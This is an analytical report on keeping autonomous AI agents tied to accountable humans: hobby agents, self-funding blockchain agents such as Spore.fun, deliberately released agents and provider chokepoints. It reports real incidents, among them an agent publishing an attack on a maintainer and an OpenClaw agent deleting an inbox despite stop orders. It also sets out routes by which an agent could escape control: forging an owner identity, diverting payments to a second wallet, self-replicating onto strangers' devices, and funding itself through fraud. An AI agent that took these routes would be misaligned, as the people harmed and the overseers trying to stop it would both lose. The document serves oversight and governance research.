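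Shambaugh could refuse the agent's code, but he could not take down its website or revoke its access to a model. GitHub could have suspended its account, and each model provider could have cut off its own service, though each saw only part of what the agent was doing.

Requiring a person's approval before the agent published anything about a named individual would have addressed the harm more directly. The article would at least have gone to the operator first. They might still have approved it without reading it, but there would have been a record of their approval, and they could not then have said they played no part in publishing it.

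### A name and somebody watching

With a verified name, or just a working address, Shambaugh could have asked the operator on the first day to shut the agent down. He told Weiss that tracing the operator would mean subpoenaing GitHub for an email address, then subpoenaing Google, and so on, with no certainty of finding a person. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) still lists the deployer as unknown.

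The request might not have worked, because the operator already knew about the bad reaction from the agent and left the agent running. But someone who expects complaints or a lawsuit to reach them has a reason to check on their agent before it causes trouble. This incentive is probably the main way identifying operators could make them more attentive. It is weaker for people who don't understand what their agent might do, and this operator seems not to have expected an attack on anybody.

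An owner who reads everything an agent writes can correct it quickly, even if the owner is anonymous. Knowing the owner's name only lets people hold them responsible after the damage if they never check on the agent. An identity check at setup doesn't show that anyone is still monitoring the agent a month later.

Shambaugh's test for the owner shows how little some proofs of ownership establish. To stop impostors from claiming MJ Rathbun, he asked the real operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A match would show that the sender controlled the account, but not who they were or how often they checked on the agent. The agent could use its accounts too, so it could in principle have posted the key itself.

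Even a named owner who is watching may be unable to intervene. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a case from later that February involving Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Her OpenClaw agent began deleting the messages in her inbox, despite an instruction to confirm before acting. She sent it orders to stop from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the computer hosting the agent. Yue knew about the problem within moments but had no working way to stop the agent remotely.

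Identifying an operator can also cause harm. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private because he did not want a witch hunt. AI Frontiers published a design meant to address this problem by tying each agent to a human while limiting what the ID discloses. Under such a scheme, a victim might get a complaint delivered to the operator, or a court might obtain the operator's name, without the public learning who it is.

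Somebody also has to decide what to attach the name to. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a hypothetical case in which models from several companies work together and could count as one agent or many. MJ Rathbun was a small real example, since its operator swapped its models and it could rewrite its own personality file. An ID attached to the model or to the file would have needed replacing at every change. Attaching the ID to the account and the person responsible for it avoids most of this trouble, because a victim mainly needs to know whom to contact.

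The operator's precautions made identification harder. Running OpenClaw on a separate machine with separate accounts is a sensible way to protect personal data that an agent might leak, but it also leaves few traces leading back to the owner. An operator who follows good security advice can therefore become hard to find without intending to release an agent.

### What stops a forgotten hobby agent

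Suppose MJ Rathbun's operator had lost interest after the first week. Shambaugh describes people who start these agents and come back a week later to see what they have done. Some presumably never come back, but how many is unknown. *Agents Unleashed*, a report on OpenClaw's early popularity, mentions millions of installations within days and more than a million agents sent to Moltbook, a social network for agents. Neither figure shows how many agents are still running unattended. Some installations may have run for only an afternoon, and an early Tsinghua University study cited by Shambaugh estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity.

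In practice, a forgotten hobby agent stops when something it depends on runs out, usually money. If the agent calls a commercial model, the provider charges for each request and refuses further requests once the account is empty or the card fails, though the agent's program may keep running. Vesper's *Cron Jobs and Heartbeats* (2026), a blog written in the voice of a hobby agent, describes a morning when a provider stopped responding and four scheduled jobs started on time but produced nothing. This is only an anecdote about an outage, but a closed account would have much the same effect. An agent in this state does little harm, although it could start working again if service resumes.

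Checking for unpaid bills is a good way to detect that an owner has died or run out of money, but it works poorly for owners who have forgotten about their agent. These owners usually keep using the same credit card, and a charge of a few dollars a month is easy to overlook. The charges may continue even if they replace the card, because card networks often pass the new details to merchants automatically.

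Prepaid credit works better because it runs out even if the owner is solvent. A friend of Scientific American's reporter planned to give an agent a preloaded card with a $100 limit. That would last 50 days at $2 a day but 500 days at 20 cents a day, so a fixed sum becomes a looser tether as models get cheaper. Automatic top-ups remove the limit. In October 2026, Willison called for hard budget caps by default on almost everything. A cap that the provider enforces and only a person can raise would be one of the simplest tethers for hobby agents.

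Switching off the computer also stops an agent that runs on it. When Anthropic introduced scheduled tasks for its Cowork agent in February 2026, the tasks ran only while the user's computer was awake and the application was open. An owner who shut the laptop and forgot about it would have paused the agent without trying, though Willison (2026) notes that Cowork would run a skipped task once the computer woke up. He also hoped for a cloud version, which would remove the need to keep the computer awake.

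Many OpenClaw users had already got round it. According to *Agents Unleashed*, Mac Minis sold out as hobbyists bought small dedicated computers to run their agents day and night. A laptop goes to sleep when its owner stops using it, but a machine bought for the agent can keep running on a shelf for months, and it adds too little to the household electricity bill to notice. An owner who rents a server has no machine at home to notice, but does get a separate bill.

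Using several model providers makes these accidental stops less reliable. If MJ Rathbun's operator switched models by hand, a forgotten agent would have stopped when the current provider's credit ran out. If the program switched automatically, the agent would have continued until every account was empty. An open-weight model on the owner's own computer needs no account, so a forgotten agent using one would run until the hardware failed, a software update broke it, or somebody unplugged the computer.

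## Blockchain agents that outlive their owners

An agent with its own income, unlike a forgotten hobby agent, can keep paying its bills after its owner dies. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses the term "self-sovereign" for AI systems that can pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement, and argues that they are a near-term possibility. Very few exist so far. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of projects that combine AI agents with blockchains, places self-funding agents in one of the categories with the fewest projects.

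### Wallets, rented computing and sealed keys

A blockchain is a ledger that thousands of independent computers copy and check, so no single company can rewrite it. A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a secret number called a private key. The computers accept any payment validly signed with that key and can't detect whether a person or a program signed it. A program can therefore hold money without a bank account or a legal name.

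The agent might earn money by trading, selling analysis, or issuing a digital token that people buy. It can then spend the proceeds on computing. On several networks, people rent out spare hardware for cryptocurrency, and software matches jobs to machines and handles the payment without anyone having to approve the customer. An agent that earns at least as much as it spends can, in principle, keep running indefinitely.

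*Agent Inheritance Protocol* argues that an agent that runs out of money only freezes, and that anyone who tops up its wallet decades later will revive it. This is true of a simple program stored on the blockchain. But AI models are far too large to run there, so an agent on a rented server would also need a person or another program to restart the server.

An owner who keeps a copy of the private key can crudely stop the agent at any time by emptying its wallet. The owner loses that option if the agent generates its key inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents neither the operating system nor the machine's owner can read or alter. Nobody else ever has a copy of that key, including the person who deployed the agent. The processor can also issue a signed fingerprint of the program it is running, so outsiders can check that the deployer has not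 added a back door.

People have commercial reasons to give up control in this way. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed thirteen people with experience deploying such agents and found that trust was the main motive. One developer said investors are more comfortable when no human has the keys, because no human can then sell the agent's holdings and disappear.

The machine's owner can still switch it off, but the seal prevents them from seeing what they are hosting, as *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) points out. A host who wanted to stop one particular agent would not know which job to stop. The agent can also continue on another machine if copies of its program, memory and key exist elsewhere.

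### What happened to the Spore.fun agents

The best-studied example is Spore.fun, an experiment in whether AI agents could evolve outside a laboratory. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a provider of sealed hardware, launched it on December 25, 2024. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed it from January to April 2025. They collected 17,232 posts by the original agent, traced the agents' tokens on the Solana blockchain, and interviewed two core developers.

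Each agent first issues a "meme coin", a token that people buy mainly to speculate, and promotes it on the social network X. The proceeds pay the rent on its sealed hardware. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce by creating a wallet for the child, launching a new token and copying its own settings with some random changes. If the token misses the target within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent is supposed to shut itself down, and its remaining money goes into a common fund.

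Reproduction worked as designed for a few months. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one members. By May 2025 all thirteen descendants were dead, but the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet and a token valued at $1.1 million.

People intervened a good deal in the agents that Phala advertises as evolving without human intervention. Automated traders bought up each new token as soon as it appeared, which left too few for ordinary buyers and made early launches fail. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to counter them, and Hu and Rong consider these patches crucial to the survival of later generations. The agents also needed X to reach buyers. X can suspend any account it considers manipulative and requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools.

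The sources disagree about whether the developers could stop an agent. According to the 2025 study, a kill switch let them terminate any agent at will. A developer quoted by Hu and colleagues describes a narrower mechanism, in which the server stops running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. Hu and Rong write in their 2026 paper that even the original developers cannot terminate an agent after deploying it. The developer's account is probably the most reliable, because the developer worked on the mechanism and explains how it operates.

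If that account is right, Spore.fun had a working tether. A server outside the agent's control enforced it, using the token's price as the signal. The developers had set this up in advance, so no owner had to act. But the price shows whether an agent is making money, not whether anyone is responsible for it, so the tether would not stop a profitable agent whose developers had all left.

The profits did not last. By late November 2026, CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price* listed the original token's total value at about $61,600, 99.92% below its peak, with less than seven cents of trading in a day. These figures don't show whether the agent is still running. Its income from the token must be close to nothing, but savings could support it for a long time. If running the agent cost $10 a day, an invented figure, $114,000 would last 31 years, provided the agent held it in something that kept its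 value.

A more recent experiment also found that self-funding agents need a lot of help. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks on fixed monthly budgets, and counted an agent as dead if it used up its budget. One agent spent most of its daily allowance waking every five minutes and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. Websites blocked several attempts to earn money, and login failures accumulated. The agents eventually earned their first outside income, but people had created their accounts, repaired their failures and added tools the agents asked for.

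This suggests that if the owner of a self-funding agent died today, the agent would be more likely to fail because of an expired login than to run for decades. More capable agents will need fewer repairs, so this protection against abandoned agents running on is likely to weaken.

### A standard for agents whose owners die

*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, which Botao Amber Hu and Fangting wrote in August 2026, assumes that agents have overcome these practical obstacles. It is a work of speculative design, which involves creating a realistic document from an imagined future to find out what might go wrong. Working with language models, Hu and Fangting played both the designers of a rule and its attackers. The results are a thought experiment and provide no evidence of how often anything would happen. Hu also co-wrote the Spore.fun study, the interviews and *Sovereign Agents*, so these works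 do not independently support each other.

In the scenario, an owner can disappear by dying, by losing the key that controls the agent, or, if the owner is an online organisation, when its members stop voting. The blockchain records none of these events, so a dead owner looks the same as one who is asleep. The agent keeps running, but nobody corrects it as its memory fills up and new models replace old ones. Something similar happened to Spore.fun agents even while their developers were around. Hostile users repeated an insult until an agent began to use it. A developer also told Hu and colleagues that other users had flooded an agent's feed with posts about a token until the agent treated the token as its own.

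The paper considers shutting such agents down, letting them go free, or passing them on. It rejects the first because the agents run on infrastructure designed to be unstoppable, and the second because nobody would be responsible for the agent. It therefore chooses inheritance and presents a fictional standard, ERC-42424, in the format of real technical proposals for the Ethereum blockchain.

Under the standard, every agent must have a human owner or a community that governs it. The owner names an heir and can change the choice at any time. When an owner dies, a registry of deaths notifies all participating agents. The heir then has a limited period to claim the agent, and the system checks that the heir is human. If nobody claims it in time, the verified humans on the registry vote on a new owner. If too few vote, the agent passes into common ownership, much as the property of a person without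 heirs passes to the state in many countries.

Parts of this already exist. A 2025 Ethereum proposal, ERC-7878, lets a token's owner record a will and name executors, and sets a waiting period between the announcement of the owner's death and the transfer. Unlike a token, which does nothing while it waits for its new owner, the agent in the thought experiment keeps trading throughout the claim period and the vote.

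Even if ERC-42424 worked perfectly, it would not stop an agent. Most tethers halt the agent when its owner fails to respond, but this one finds it another owner. The heir could presumably give the agent a new objective but could not switch it off, since the paper assumes that no off switch exists. The paper also leaves open whether an heir may refuse, and what happens to an agent that nobody will accept. A simpler rule would suspend the agent's spending until an heir accepted the agent, but something outside the agent would have to enforce it.

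### False deaths and false owners

Hu and Fangting then look for ways to abuse their own standard. A thief could bribe or forge the witnesses who certify deaths, so that the system transfers a living person's agents to somebody else. Someone who holds a dead owner's keys could suppress the news and keep collecting the agent's income. Most seriously, a system that automatically transfers valuable property when the owner dies could give someone a reason to kill the owner.

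Their designers respond by adding checks. Several independent witnesses must put down deposits and agree that the owner has died, the owner has time to object, and transfers take effect only after a delay. These measures deal reasonably well with false reports of death. They also bring back the registrars and notaries that blockchains were meant to make unnecessary, and they make a verified human identity more valuable, which gives people more reason to fake one.

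In the last attack, the agent invents its own owner. It obtains false identity documents, pays people to pass identity checks on its behalf, and registers the false identity as its owner's heir. When the real owner dies, ownership passes to this heir, so the agent in effect owns itself. The registry shows a verified human owner, but no such person exists for a court to summon. The designers can demand stronger proof of identity, but a sufficiently capable agent may be able to pass that too, and the paper identifies no point at which this escalation would end.

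This objection applies to any tether that consists mainly of a name in a register. A human operator avoiding responsibility could buy a false identity the same way, even without an especially capable agent. The objection also undermines the assumption that nobody is trying to keep a neglected agent running, because here the agent itself is trying. Repeating the identity check every few months would make whoever is behind the false owner maintain the deception, which is harder than deceiving a registrar once, but it would not stop an agent that could afford to pay the same people again.

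The standard has a more basic weakness, which the authors acknowledge. Compliance is voluntary, because anyone can deploy an agent that ignores it.

### Fitting the tether while the owner is alive

When an owner neglects an agent, someone else can usually still enforce the tether, such as an employer or a model provider. But an agent that pays its own bills with keys nobody else has may never have had an outside enforcer. Its owner may have given it sole control of the keys only to reassure investors, while intending to supervise it for years. If the owner then dies, the agent is as hard to stop as one released deliberately.

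Tethers therefore deal with neglect only if someone fits them before the owner disappears and the enforcer still exists afterwards. Adding a tether later may be impossible, since one developer Hu and colleagues interviewed said that a kill switch inside sealed hardware is very difficult unless it is built in from the start.

Some of the necessary parts are available. According to another developer in the same study, the key that authorises changes to a sealed agent can belong to one person, to several people jointly, or to an organisation that votes. A single keyholder is no help if that person was the owner and has died. If any three of five keyholders can authorise changes together, the arrangement still works after two of them die. An organisation can still vote after any one member dies, but this arrangement fails if the members lose interest.

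A blockchain could also enforce the tether. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs exactly as written, and even its author cannot change it unless the program allows changes. An owner could put the agent's money in a contract that pays it $300 a month, only if the owner has signed a confirmation within the past 90 days. If the owner died, the agent could receive about $900 more and then nothing. The computers that maintain the blockchain would enforce the limit and the agent could not rewrite it, so the tether would be hard to remove for the same reason these agents are hard to stop.

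The agent could escape the limit by asking customers to pay into a second wallet. To prevent this, the owner would have to build the agent so that it could accept money only through the contract, and let outsiders verify the sealed program. An owner who lost the signing key would also lose the use of the agent, so a backup keyholder would be sensible. Hu and Rong call for research into pre-deployment commitments of this general kind, because little may be possible later.

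Legal changes could help, but only if somebody can enforce them. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) consider an AI that pays its own server costs and causes harm years after its owner's death. They suggest that a court could proceed against the AI directly, seize its capital or order the "arrest" of its software. That solves the problem of having nobody to sue, but if the only key to the AI's wallet is inside sealed hardware, no official can open it. The court would then have to direct its order at a company that the agent depends on.

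### Whether outside services are enough

These agents depend on many companies. One builder told Hu and colleagues that most agents today collapse if someone cuts off their data feeds or their access to other software, and another noted that the models do not run on the blockchain. Truth Terminal, an early agent famous for its association with a token that peaked at about $1 billion, relied on an account that X could have suspended. Hyperdimensional treats agents that pay for their own computing and whose weights are in no single place as something still to come.

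The agents that exist now would almost certainly stop working if X, the model provider and the server host all refused to serve them. An agent built entirely on replaceable services would be harder to stop, because it could move to another supplier after each refusal.

The larger difficulty is that the companies an agent needs have no particular reason to refuse it. A self-funding agent pays on time, so they would not cut it off for nonpayment. X would not know that the agent's developer had died, and the host of a sealed program would not know that it was hosting an agent. Someone would have to discover that the agent had no owner and then persuade several companies to act, probably only after the agent had caused harm.

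Dependence on outside services would tether agents if those services regularly required proof that a responsible person was still present and refused agents that could not provide it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* expects control to move in this direction, with websites delisting ownerless agents, data services refusing them and issuers of some digital money freezing their funds. The paper calls this quarantine because it isolates an agent without ending it. It may be hard to know when the quarantine can end. One developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* warned that it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down for good and will not start again somewhere else.

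## Agents released without an owner on self-hosted models

A developer who locks away an agent's keys to reassure investors may still want to look after the agent. But for someone who wants an agent to have no owner at all, the obvious choice is an open-weight model on a machine that no other company controls. There is then no employer to search for the agent, no model provider to suspend its account and no hosting company to kill the process. This is the hardest case for tethers and the one with the least evidence, since most writing about it consists of forecasts, hypotheticals and reports of people's plans.

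### Why an operator can ignore a check in their own software

The developers of a popular agent program could require every copy to have a permit from a registered owner. Once a day, the program would check the permit's signature and date, and shut down if the permit was missing or invalid. This would stop many forgotten agents.

But the check is only part of the program, and on an ordinary computer the operator can run a version without it. A digital signature can make a permit practically impossible to forge, but the operator doesn't need a permit if the program no longer checks for one. Training a model to stop working when it has no owner has the same weakness, because the operator can run a different model, and nobody can take back a copy the operator has already downloaded.

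Sealed hardware of the kind Spore.fun uses can prove to outsiders that a program is running unaltered, so an outsider could insist on dealing only with programs that contain the owner check. But only that refusal enforces the check, and an operator who doesn't need the outsider can run the agent on other hardware. Manufacturers could also sell machines that run only approved software, as makers of phones and game consoles do, but people run open-weight models on ordinary computers without this restriction.

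A check in the operator's own software constrains only operators who want it to, but many do. A company may worry about staff turnover, a hobbyist may know they tend to lose interest in projects, and an artist may want an agent to run for exactly one year. If the check were on by default, it would probably also stop a few agents that people released deliberately but carelessly.

Company law contains a similar default. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes how someone could found a limited liability company, bind it to follow an AI's decisions, and then resign as its only member. Under the model statute for American states, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. However, Fagan reads the statute as letting the founder's operating agreement override this deadline, and New York's version allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement sets.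 If Fagan's reading is right, founders can opt out of this default too, though courts have yet to settle how long such a company could last.

### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) gives the most systematic account of how an agent could become independent of its operator. It describes four levels of independence, each removing one more way to stop the agent.

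| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts, computing and money that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor ends the process or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Holds its own money and earns enough to cover its costs | Whoever hosts the one running copy shuts it down, however much money it has |
| 3. Replicating | Rents new machines and moves its keys, memory and instructions to them | Others remove copies faster than the agent makes them |
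| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Changes its own strategies, tools and code when conditions change | No single company or authority can |

In what Qu and colleagues call "launch-and-detach", a developer starts an agent, and its survival then no longer depends on the developer's wishes or on any one organisation's systems. The agents they analyse keep the goal their developer gave them, such as long-term survival or a steady income, and adapt only their methods. Launch-and-detach differs from escape because the agent may still be doing what its developer asked, years after the developer died or came to regret launching it.

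Level 4 is hard to reach, according to the paper, because small errors build up over long tasks and agents that modify themselves often break something that worked before. An agent released with today's tools would more plausibly be at Level 1 or 2, which affects how detached its operator can be.

If the operator keeps the machine at home, no provider can cut the agent off, but the machine, the internet connection and the electricity bill still tie the operator to it. Police who trace the connection can seize the machine. If the operator rents a server instead, the hosting company can stop the agent. An operator at the lower levels has to accept one of these risks. Level 3 reduces both because the agent can survive the loss of any one machine, but it costs more, and the agent has to find the money.

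### Whether the agent can pay its way

An agent that nobody supports has to earn its keep. Qu and colleagues express the condition for Level 2 as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over a given period, such as a week. Its costs over that period are running the model, outside tools, rented computers and storage, cryptocurrency transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries. If E[R] covers these costs, the agent can keep running without a sponsor.

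The paper reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, puts the cost of running its M2.5 model at about $1 an hour in some configurations, or $168 for a week of continuous operation. It also reports that an agent built by someone else published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A hypothetical agent with those costs and earnings would clear about $32 a week.

These figures come from different systems, so they only illustrate the arithmetic. Nobody has reported an agent that earned $200 while costing $168. The blogging agent made about ten cents a post at best, through a platform that could have stopped paying it. If failures and repeated attempts added 20% to the running cost, the $32 profit would become a loss.

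Agents would replicate slowly on such a margin. As a made-up example, an agent that saved four weeks of running costs, $672, before starting a copy would need 21 weeks at $32 a week. Qu and colleagues' condition for Level 3 is that new copies appear faster than others take existing ones down, so these agents would have to survive for more than 21 weeks on average. The population would grow if the hosting company took six months to act on complaints, but die out if it took one month.

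An agent must break even to run indefinitely, but one that falls short can still last long enough to do a lot of harm if its operator leaves it money. For example, an agent that costs $168 a week to run and earns $100 would take a little under three years to use up $10,000.

With self-hosting, the operator buys the machine in advance, and after that the main expense is power. A computer drawing 300 watts uses about 50 kilowatt-hours a week, which costs less than $8 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Almost any income would cover that, but the bill goes to the operator's address, and the agent runs only as long as somebody pays the bill.

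### What agents can now earn

When Qu and colleagues wrote, the evidence on agents' earning power was poor. They relied on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects in 23 fields, including design, architecture and video animation, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. An agent attempts each project from start to finish, and judges compare the result with what a client would expect from a hired professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent passed on six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

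That evidence is badly out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that by the middle of 2026 the best score was 15.8%, or about 38 projects, from Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic announced an upgraded version in November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, so the best score is probably higher by now. The average project is worth nearly $600, so one completed job could pay for more than three weeks of computing at $168 a week.

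A released agent would earn less than this implies, for a few reasons. Fable runs only through accounts that Anthropic or its partners can close, so a self-hosted agent would have to use a less capable open-weight model. Each agent in the test also gets a complete brief. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this test and two similar ones in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole job. A freelancer also has to find clients, persuade them, handle revisions and get paid, and the OpenLife agents had trouble even keeping their website logins working.

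Competition would also push earnings down. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, expects so many agents to compete for ordinary online work that it pays only enough for them to subsist. He therefore expects many of them to turn to crime, where margins can be higher. Qu and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent that adjusts its methods to bring in more money may find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. An agent can cover its costs with stolen money as well as earned money, so releasing one with a goal as harmless-sounding as "support yourself" could still lead it to cause harm.

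Being capable of paid work still looks like a smaller hurdle for an agent than it did in April. But the agent also has to get hired, get paid and stay online, and all of these involve companies that can refuse.

### Why someone would give up an agent

One proposed motive for releasing an agent without an owner is to avoid tax. In a Bloomberg column in April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why anyone would own an AI and pay tax on it when they could program it to serve them, renounce ownership and get its services tax-free. Fagan, a law professor, developed the argument using the example of an automated service that prepares simple tax returns. If nobody can find the service's owner, its profits are hard to tax, so it can charge less than a competitor with a known owner. Customers who see no other difference will choose the cheaper service, and ownerless services will gradually displace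 owned ones.

Fagan also considers liability. The maker of a supposedly unowned agent could secretly program it to work for them. If the agent caused an accident, it would look like an independent contractor outside the maker's control. It could also collect payments from customers and secretly pass them to the maker.

Both writers reason from incentives, and neither reports anyone who has done this. The incentive also looks weak at present. The imaginary agent that clears $32 a week would make about $1,660 a year, so at a 30% tax rate its owner would save around $500 by committing tax fraud. The incentive becomes serious only if single agents earn a great deal or one person can run thousands of them.

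Renouncing ownership may not work either. Cowen thought that agents created by other agents, without instructions from a person, would belong to nobody. Fagan disagrees and would assign any traceable agent to its maker. If nobody can trace the maker but the agent is on a private server, Fagan would generally hold the server's owner responsible, partly because that person can switch it off. Someone running an agent on their own server would therefore gain little by declaring it ownerless. For untraceable agents elsewhere, Fagan would give ownership to whoever first takes control of them, and would offer bounties for capturing agents that aren't worth owning. This rule applies whether the original owner lost the agent or hid their connection to it, so a court would not have to establish intent, but it still depends on somebody capturing the agent.

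The other motives, performance art and the conviction that computation can never be unsafe, have nothing to do with money. The main evidence for them is what people told Ball, who wrote about it in September 2026. Ball gives no names or numbers, and people often don't do what they say they will. But Ball apparently heard this from them directly, which is better evidence of motive than an argument about what a rational tax evader would do.

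Qu and colleagues suggest that some developers might release agents as open-ended experiments, much as others launched Bitcoin and the World Wide Web without seeking profit. They also see a commercial reason to make agents independent. A developer whose agent relies on one platform can lose the whole business if the platform suspends the account, so an agent that can move elsewhere is a safer investment. But a developer with that motive wants independence from platforms, and would presumably prefer to keep a means of controlling the agent.

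### Releasers who still collect money

Where an agent's money goes shows how fully a person has released it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes three arrangements for an agent that makes copies of itself.

With a shared wallet, all the copies pay into and draw on one account that the developer set up. The developer can take the profits and can also shut the agents down by emptying the account, so they have not detached from the agents at all. A court that locates the developer can order them to empty it.

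With two wallets, each copy of the agent keeps its own money for running costs. When its balance passes a set threshold, it sends a share of the surplus to a second wallet that the developer can use. The developer keeps an income but gives up control, because emptying the second wallet doesn't affect the copies' own funds. Most blockchains are public, so investigators could follow the payments and may be able to identify the developer when the money reaches an exchange that verifies its customers' identities, although some services can obscure the trail. Finding the developer gives the authorities somebody to tax, sue or prosecute, but it doesn't stop the agent.

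If each copy has its own wallet, it keeps everything it earns. The developer has no control over the copies and gets no income from them, so there are no payments to trace back to the developer.

Qu and colleagues expect the first two arrangements to appear earliest because they are profitable. If so, the first people to release agents will mostly be those investigators could trace. Fagan's tax evader is in this group, since evading tax is only worthwhile if the evader receives the income. Cowen's version is harder to detect because somebody who takes the benefit as services, such as having the agent write software, receives no money. Investigators would have to find the messages between that person and the agent.

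The people Ball met are more likely to choose independent wallets. Those who want to make a point about computation don't need the agent's income, and may feel that taking it would spoil the gesture. An artist might still sign the work, which would make them easy to find and perhaps to punish, but after the release they would have no more power over the agent than anyone else.

Legal penalties therefore have to work mainly by deterring people. Ball thinks deliberate release may one day be a crime. Qu and colleagues doubt that the threat of prosecution would deter people who act from ideology, curiosity or malice, especially if release is cheap and anonymous. The threat would probably deter some well-resourced people with public reputations, who have more to lose than an anonymous hobbyist.

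### Copies on other people's devices

Police can seize a releaser's own machine, and a hosting company can shut down a rented one. An agent that spread to strangers' devices would avoid both problems. It would also have almost no computing costs, so the break-even condition would hardly matter. Such an agent would be a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, and spreading it would be illegal in most countries.

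In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded in October that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices. In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The split model produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second, so a 300-word reply would take about 17 minutes.

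The third test involved spreading across a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. None of the other open-weight models tested completed the whole process.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the study's main simplifications. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. The model that could spread was too large for the devices, so it directed the process from a separate server. Models small enough for cheap hardware could not complete the spread. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will be able to do so by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

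Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". As Nolan reports, Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that nothing protected the target machines. The lack of protection is the most damaging point, although many real devices are badly protected too. The instructions matter a good deal to the risk of a model spreading on its own, but much less to deliberate release, because a person who wanted an agent to spread would tell it to.

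If such an agent existed, tethers would be largely irrelevant to it. It would run on infected devices without their owners' knowledge, so the operator would have no machine that could be seized and no bill to leave unpaid. Each owner could unplug one device, but nobody could stop the rest from a central point. Zhou and Freeman expect the agent to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over a period of days, which would give manufacturers and network operators some time to react.

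### How many releases there have been

No deliberate release of a fully self-sovereign agent appears to have been documented. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no such agents existed, and pointed to two partial attempts, Truth Terminal and Spore.fun. Neither is a clear example of an operator giving up control, because Truth Terminal relied heavily on one social media account and Spore.fun on its developers' repairs. In September, Ball was still writing about releases as something people planned. In October, Zhou and Freeman wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

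The lack of known cases is reasonable evidence that few people have released agents to make a statement, but much weaker evidence that few have done so for money. Performance art needs an audience, so if an artist had released a swarm of agents, people would probably have heard about it. A tax evader would try to keep the release secret, and a small agent that paid its bills and bothered nobody might go unnoticed for years.

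Qu and colleagues argue that even rare releases could matter, as early computer viruses and networks of hijacked computers did. The comparison is fair for agents that replicate, because one released agent can become thousands. It is less convincing for a single self-funding agent on one machine, which is roughly the most that anyone could release today. Such an agent could still seriously harm particular people, but it would need a host, a way to get paid and websites that accept it as a user.

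## Model providers and rented computing as enforcement points

An agent often uses its model provider more than any other outside company. A rented model chooses each step the agent takes, so if the provider refuses a request, the agent's program has no next step to carry out. A chokepoint is a service that many agents need and whose provider can refuse agents without a valid tether. Model providers look like strong chokepoints because only a few companies offer the best models.

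### What a provider could require

A provider could verify each customer's identity before granting access. It could issue keys that expire after, say, 90 days unless a person signs in to renew them. It could also require a named contact for each key, so that a complaint about an agent reaches someone who can stop it, and limit how long an agent may run without a person taking part.

That last condition resembles Zittrain's proposal that an agent pause after a set number of steps, though he didn't specify who would count them. A model provider can, because every step reaches its servers as a request and the operator can't edit the provider's count.

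Providers can't easily tell which agent sent a request or whether anyone is watching that agent. A shop's customer-service chatbot might send 10,000 requests in a morning with the staff's knowledge, while a forgotten agent that checks one website might send ten requests a night. If owners had to sign in again after every 10,000 requests, this would interrupt the chatbot daily but let the forgotten agent run for almost three years. A time limit works better against neglect. If owners had to sign in every 90 days, the shop would do so four times a year and the forgotten agent would stop within three months.

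### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced organisation verification as a condition for using its more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Under the current rules, set out in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may require business verification, identity verification or both before a customer can use certain models and features. A business gives its legal name, address and official documents, which OpenAI may compare with registration or tax records. An individual shows a physical government ID and, if asked, takes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for one person to control hundreds of accounts. But a customer who fails verification keeps their existing access.

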